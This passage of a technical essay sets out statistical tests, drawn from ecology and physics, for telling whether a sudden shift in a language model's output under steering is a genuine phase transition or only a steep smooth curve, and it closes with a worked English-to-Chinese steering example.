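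Hillebrand and colleagues also simulated data with known thresholds. Their tests detected the thresholds when there was no noise but missed most of them when noise was moderate. They acknowledge that the real data may therefore contain undetected thresholds, but argue that a threshold nobody can locate is of little use for setting safe limits.

Critics replied that particular ecosystems show good evidence of thresholds, and that pooling systems with thresholds in different places makes them harder to detect. They also argued that knowing a threshold exists is useful even if its position is uncertain, because it gives people a reason to be careful. *Special feature: measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* points to sediment records showing that ecosystems have reorganised several times in response to past environmental changes. *Failures to disagree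 are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy development* attributes part of the dispute to differences in scale and method, since some researchers look for general patterns and others study how one system works.

A steering curve averaged over many prompts can blur thresholds in the same way. But a language model researcher can rerun the same prompt at any steering strength, while ecologists can rarely repeat an experiment on the same lake under slightly different pressure.

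## Which tests separate a jump from a steep curve?

It makes sense to start with the tests of a sharp curve that take the least compute. These need only one prompt and a finer sweep, and they settle many cases. Tests for bistability and phase transitions need long texts or several system sizes.

### Plot the log-odds

The researcher first plots the log-odds of the two competing answers against intervention strength. If the plot is a straight line, the softmax or the decoding rule produced the jump. If it bends where the probability jumps, something earlier in the model contributed, and plotting the two logits separately shows which one caused the bend.

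This works well when the researcher can read the logits directly. A small sample of answers can't show the shape of the curve at its ends, where the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If none of 20 completions shows the behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), so the log-odds could lie anywhere below about −1.8, and a bend at −4 would go undetected.

A bend at very high strengths is hard to interpret. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that strong steering pushes activations out of the region where their theory applies, so they focus on moderate strengths. The researcher should also repeat the next tests on the late activations, which a straight line in log-odds leaves untested.

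### Refine the grid

On a smooth curve, the largest step between neighbouring points shrinks as the points move closer together. A true jump keeps its size. The table compares a jump from 0 to 1 with a logistic curve whose log-odds have a slope of 20, when the midpoint falls halfway between two points:

| Spacing | Largest step, logistic curve | Largest step, true jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 1 |
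| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 1 |

At the coarsest spacing, the logistic curve could easily look like a jump. Once the differences between neighboring measurements shrink in proportion to the spacing, the researcher can report a slope instead.

Sampling noise doesn't shrink as the spacing shrinks, so it can look like a jump in this test. Repeating the test with fresh samples distinguishes the two, because a real jump reappears at the same place, while a chance difference usually doesn't.

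Rounding also limits how small a useful step can be. In BF16, the next number after 1 is 1 + 1/128, so very small steps leave some entries of an activation unchanged and make others jump. Higher precision lowers this limit but doesn't remove it. When Jones estimated slopes of the soft-token loop in 64-bit arithmetic, smaller steps reduced the errors until the steps reached about three millionths, after which the errors grew again.

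The log-odds of a dense model cannot truly jump, so a step that remains when the intervention is varied in smaller increments probably comes from rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, it may come from the model switching experts. A curve that this test identifies as smooth may still be extremely steep, and the test doesn't show why.

### Look for two groups

If a system has two stable states, measurements near the midpoint should fall into two groups with few values in between. Yes/no labels and chosen tokens cannot show this, because they take only two values whatever happens inside the model. The researcher needs a continuous internal measure, such as the position of a late activation along the line between two reference activations.

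A single forward pass gives one value at each intervention strength, so the spread of values must come from many prompts or many sampled texts. If prompts have different thresholds, some will be below their threshold and others above it at any one strength. Two groups then appear even if every prompt responds smoothly. Comparing each prompt at its own midpoint reduces this problem.

A steep function can also make one group look like two. If the log-odds follow a normal distribution across prompts, centred on zero with a standard deviation above √2 (about 1.4), the probabilities have two peaks, one on each side of 50%. The researcher should therefore check the log-odds as well as the probabilities, and early layers as well as late ones.

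The dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan introduced in 1985, checks whether data have more than one peak. Let F(x) be the share of measurements at or below x. The dip is the largest vertical gap between F and the closest matching curve G that belongs to a single-peaked distribution:

dip = min over G of max over x |F(x) − G(x)|

To judge whether the dip is large, the researcher draws many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution and counts how many have a dip at least as large. The uniform distribution is the usual comparison because it is the flattest single-peaked distribution.

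The test can miss groups that overlap. Two equally large groups with the same bell-shaped spread produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. In very large samples, trivial irregularities are enough to make the test reject a single peak, as Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) warn in *Z-Dip*. They propose a standardised score, which subtracts the average dip of uniform samples of the same size and divides by the standard deviation of those dips. When the data do have two peaks, this score still grows with the square root of the sample size, so a high score can reflect a large sample instead of widely separated groups.

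Mixture models can find overlapping groups. The researcher fits one bell curve and then a sum of two, and compares the fits after penalizing the second for its extra parameters. But this assumes that a single group would be bell-shaped. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), which looks for distinct sizes of animal ornaments, points out that two bell curves will generally fit a single skewed group better than one curve will. It uses the dip test as a more conservative check.

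Even two clear groups may come from the sampled text. If sorting the answers by their first few tokens reproduces the groups, the early choice of tokens is enough to explain them.

### Sweep up and down

To test for hysteresis, the researcher raises the strength slowly while the model keeps writing, then lowers it without clearing the text.

A gap between the upward and downward curves could mean that the system has two stable states or that it responds slowly. Repeating the sweep at half the speed helps distinguish these, because a gap caused by slow response shrinks towards zero as the sweep slows, while one caused by permanently stable states approaches a fixed width. The researcher also has to check whether the text alone preserves the effect of earlier steering, for example by pasting the same text into a run without steering.

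No waiting time is certain to be long enough. One loop that Jones first classified as chaotic settled into a cycle only after 97,500 steps.

Jones also shows that an abrupt change from a fixed start doesn't prove that a bifurcation happened at that setting. In the region where two families of cycles coexist, Jones examined eight places where the loop's output from a fixed start switched from one family to the other. At two of them, both families were stable on both sides of the switch, so the fixed start had moved from one basin to the other. At two others, one family ended. The remaining four were unresolved.

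### Compare sizes and try to collapse the curves

For a phase transition in the strict sense, the next test is finite-size scaling. Near a continuous transition, a quantity Q in a system of size L should follow

Q(t, L) = L^a g(t L^b)

In the scaling form Q = L^a g(tL^b), Q is the measured quantity, L is the size, t is the distance from the transition point, a and b are exponents, and g is the same function for every size. The researcher plots Q/L^a against tL^b and adjusts the exponents and the transition point until the curves for different sizes coincide.

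*Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011) tests this on the two-dimensional Ising model, where the exact answer is known. With grids of 64 to 512 spins per side, the best collapse recovered both exponents to within 0.2%. Adding grids of 32 made the fit marginally poor and its estimate of the critical temperature about three error bars too high.

Small systems can mislead more seriously. Beach, Wang and Sandvik (2005), in *Data collapse in the critical region using finite-size scaling with subleading corrections*, warn that researchers can force data to collapse with incorrect parameters. They simulated three-dimensional Ising grids with only 4 to 14 spins per side. The simple formula gave a critical temperature of 4.500 with a stated error of 0.002, but adding corrections for small sizes raised the estimate to 4.5114, in line with other studies.

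With only two sizes, a collapse may not test anything, because any two logistic curves of different steepness can be made to collapse. One choice of b matches their slopes, and one choice of transition point lines up their midpoints. A real check requires at least three sizes.

### The Binder cumulant

The Binder cumulant describes the shape of a distribution and needs no fitted exponents. If m is an order parameter that is symmetric around zero, such as magnetisation, then

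U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets again mean averages. If m always equals +m₀ or −m₀, then ⟨m⁴⟩ = ⟨m²⟩² and U is 2/3. If m follows a bell curve around zero, ⟨m⁴⟩ is three times ⟨m²⟩² and U is 0.

As a magnet cools through a continuous transition, U rises from near 0 to near 2/3, more steeply in larger magnets. The curves for different sizes cross close to the critical temperature. The crossing is more informative than sharpening alone, because it requires U to fall with size above the crossing temperature and rise with size below it. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) notes that the lack of a single crossing could indicate a smooth crossover.

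In some first-order transitions, U instead develops a negative dip that deepens as the system grows, but the dip can appear only in large systems. In a magnet with competing interactions, *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* found negative values from a side length of 8 at one ratio of the interactions, but only from about 32 at another, where the transition was weaker. *Finite-size scaling theory of Rényi thermal entropy* (2025) reports a weak first-order transition in a quantum magnet in which U had no negative values even at a side length of 256.

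*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) applies the test to networks that learn addition. Curves of a Binder-like ratio for different sizes crossed near a common point, with no significant drift as size changed. A power law in size also fitted the fluctuations better than a formula in which they level off, which counts against a smooth crossover. The measure is always positive, so the values 0 and 2/3 lose their usual meaning, but a crossing can still be informative.

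A steering vector that favours one answer acts like a magnetic field rather than temperature, so steering needs a different set-up. In a cold magnet, U is close to 2/3 at every field, so sweeping the field produces no crossing. The researcher can instead hold the steering strength at the midpoint and vary the length of the text and the sampling temperature. Let m run from −1, when no sentence shows the concept, to +1, when all of them do. If each of N sentences shows the concept or not independently of the others, U at the midpoint is 2/(3N), which is 0.07 for 10 sentences and 0.007 for 100. If all the sentences in a text always agree, U is 2/3 at every length.

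### Fluctuations and slow recovery

Near many bifurcations, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose a deviation x follows

x → λx + noise

With noise of variance 1, the variance of x is 1/(1 − λ²), which is 1.3 when λ is 0.5, 5.3 when λ is 0.9, and 50 when λ is 0.99. The correlation between successive values equals λ, so it rises too. At a fold, λ reaches 1, so ecologists look for rising variance and correlation as early warnings of a collapse.

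In language model experiments, a rise in variance can come from the measure itself. If p is the probability of a "yes", the variance of a yes/no output is p(1 − p), which rises from 0.09 at p = 0.1 to 0.25 at p = 0.5 on any S-curve. Measuring recovery also requires a process that unfolds over time, such as text generation.

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows that collapses caused by chance can also produce the warning signs of a bifurcation. The paper simulated populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. The conditions never changed, so no bifurcation occurred, but 266 populations collapsed by chance. Before collapsing, these populations were more likely than other runs of the same simulation to show rising variance and correlation. To fall that low, a population had to drift far from its usual size in a quick run of similar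 steps, which raises both statistics.

Choosing only the cases that collapsed therefore creates false warnings. A researcher would make the same mistake by studying only conversations in which a model eventually broke its instructions. Repeating the experiment and including every run avoids this bias. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted an explicit model of an approaching fold. It gave no false warnings in the 266 cases, though they caution that such models are not immune. Their earlier paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), shows that catching more real transitions means accepting more false alarms, and that simple statistics can be unreliable even under ideal conditions.

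Early warning signals can also fail without any selection. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but have no critical transition. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, show that populations in ecological models can collapse without the usual signals. Whether a signal appears depends on which direction in the system loses stability, so a researcher who measures only one activation direction could miss the signal.

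### Detection without an order parameter

When nobody knows what to measure, a researcher can compare the output distributions on either side of each setting, as Arnold and colleagues did for temperature. Their score measures how well an ideal classifier could tell which side an output came from, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right).

In one test, Mistral-7B-Instruct had to say whether a number was larger than 42, and the number was varied. The score peaked at 42 and was nearly flat elsewhere. Several base models, which had no instruction training, showed no peak. The method thus located the change without any information about the question. But the correct answer itself switches at 42, so a sharp change there doesn't require two stable states.

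For neighbouring settings, the score becomes proportional to the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a distribution is to a parameter. If the log-odds between two outputs rise linearly with slope k, the Fisher information is k² p(1 − p), the same expression as the curvature of the steering loss. A smooth response therefore produces a peak at the midpoint here too. How the peak's height grows with text length is more informative. The peak for N sentences is N times as high as for one if the sentences respond independently, and N² times as high if they all switch together and their log-odds add up. If the first sentence alone decides the rest, the peak doesn't grow.

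### Controls and predictions

Controls show whether a sharp change depends on the chosen direction, on realistic activations or on training:

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Any change of this size has the same effect |
| Differences between random pairs of activations | Any direction with realistic statistics has the same effect |
| Synthetic activations as starting points | The effect needs only the right lengths, averages or covariances |
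| Untrained models | The architecture alone produces the effect |

Random vectors are the easiest control to pass, because models are often insensitive to them. Even so, the direction being tested may not produce a larger response than random ones on every prompt. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations towards a wealth or gender direction, the median response was clearly larger than for random directions, but at some angles the response was larger for only 63% of prompts.

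Researchers can build several increasingly realistic versions of synthetic activations. Finlayson and colleagues began with random directions scaled to typical lengths, then tried the shuffled and Gaussian versions described earlier. After seeing barriers between real activations, they checked the result on 128 new pairs, which guards against patterns found by chance.

All these controls test whether an effect is specific, not whether it is abrupt. A steering vector with a steep but linear effect on log-odds would easily pass the first two.

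The strongest test is to predict the threshold for prompts or models that were not used to find it. A successful prediction supports the theory behind it, but that theory need not involve a phase transition. Bigelow and colleagues predicted crossovers from a smooth formula, while Jones predicted delays from a law for folds. The researcher should therefore look for a case where the rival explanations imply different results, and write down the predictions before running the test.

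### One sweep from start to finish

Suppose a researcher steers a dense model from English to Chinese, using a prompt written half in each language. They raise the strength α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and use greedy decoding. The answers are in English up to 0.4 and in Chinese from 0.5. Unknown to the researcher, the log-odds that the next sentence is in Chinese are

log-odds = 20(α − 0.45) + 4m

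where m is 1 after a Chinese sentence and −1 after an English one, as in the earlier example, and 0 at the start of an answer.

The log-odds for the first sentence rise in a straight line from −9 to 11, passing −1 at α = 0.4 and 1 at α = 0.5, so greedy decoding produced the switch.

Sampling on a finer grid can separate a jump from a steep curve. On a coarse grid, a late activation seems to jump, covering 96% of its range between 0.4 and 0.5. With a spacing of 0.01 the largest step is 20% of the range, and with 0.001 it is 2%. Because the largest step keeps shrinking with the spacing, the activation is crossing a steep plateau boundary rather than jumping.

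To test for groups, the researcher samples 1,000 20-sentence answers at α = 0.45 and averages a late activation over each answer. The averages form two clear groups, and the dip test rejects the hypothesis of a single peak. But 71% of the answers stay in one language throughout, and the first sentence usually predicts the group. The groups therefore reflect an early choice of language and are not evidence of two stable states within a forward pass.

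A test for hysteresis checks whether the language switches at a different α when α rises than when it falls. The model writes 200 sentences while α rises from 0 to 1, then 200 more while it falls. The language typically first switches near 0.52 on the way up and 0.38 on the way down. With 1,000 sentences each way, the gap nearly disappears, so neither language is permanently stable. Pasting in Chinese text from another run has the same effect as having steered the model into Chinese earlier, which shows that earlier steering affects the switch through the text already written.

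Size: the researcher holds α at 0.45 and calculates the Binder cumulant from the balance of the two languages in each text.

| Sentences | U at sampling temperature 1 | U at sampling temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

U falls with length at both temperatures, so the curves do not cross and there is no sign of a transition between the two temperatures. If the texts had been no longer than 200 sentences, the right-hand column could have looked like a stable ordered phase.

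In the recovery test, the researcher inserts one Chinese sentence into an English text. The model returns to English after an average of 2 sentences at α = 0.25, 8 at 0.35, 56 at 0.45 and 404 at 0.55. Recovery becomes much slower, but the log-odds of returning fall at a constant rate as α increases, with no jump at 0.45.

In the detection test, the difference between output distributions for the first sentence peaks at 0.45. A straight line in log-odds with a slope of 20 also predicts a peak there, so the peak does not distinguish a jump from a steep curve.

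In the controls, random vectors of the same length barely change the log-odds, and differences between random pairs of activations change them only slightly, so the response is specific to the language direction.

To test whether the slope predicts where new prompts switch, the researcher measures the log-odds of 100 new prompts without steering. If the log-odds always rise by 20 per unit of steering strength, a prompt that starts at −12 should switch at 0.6 and one that starts at −6 should switch at 0.3. If there were a fixed boundary along the steering direction, every prompt would switch near 0.45. Suppose 92 of the 100 prompts switch within 0.02 of the strength predicted by the constant slope. The researcher can then report that the response is steep and smooth and carries over to new prompts, and that the tendency to stay in one language comes from the text.
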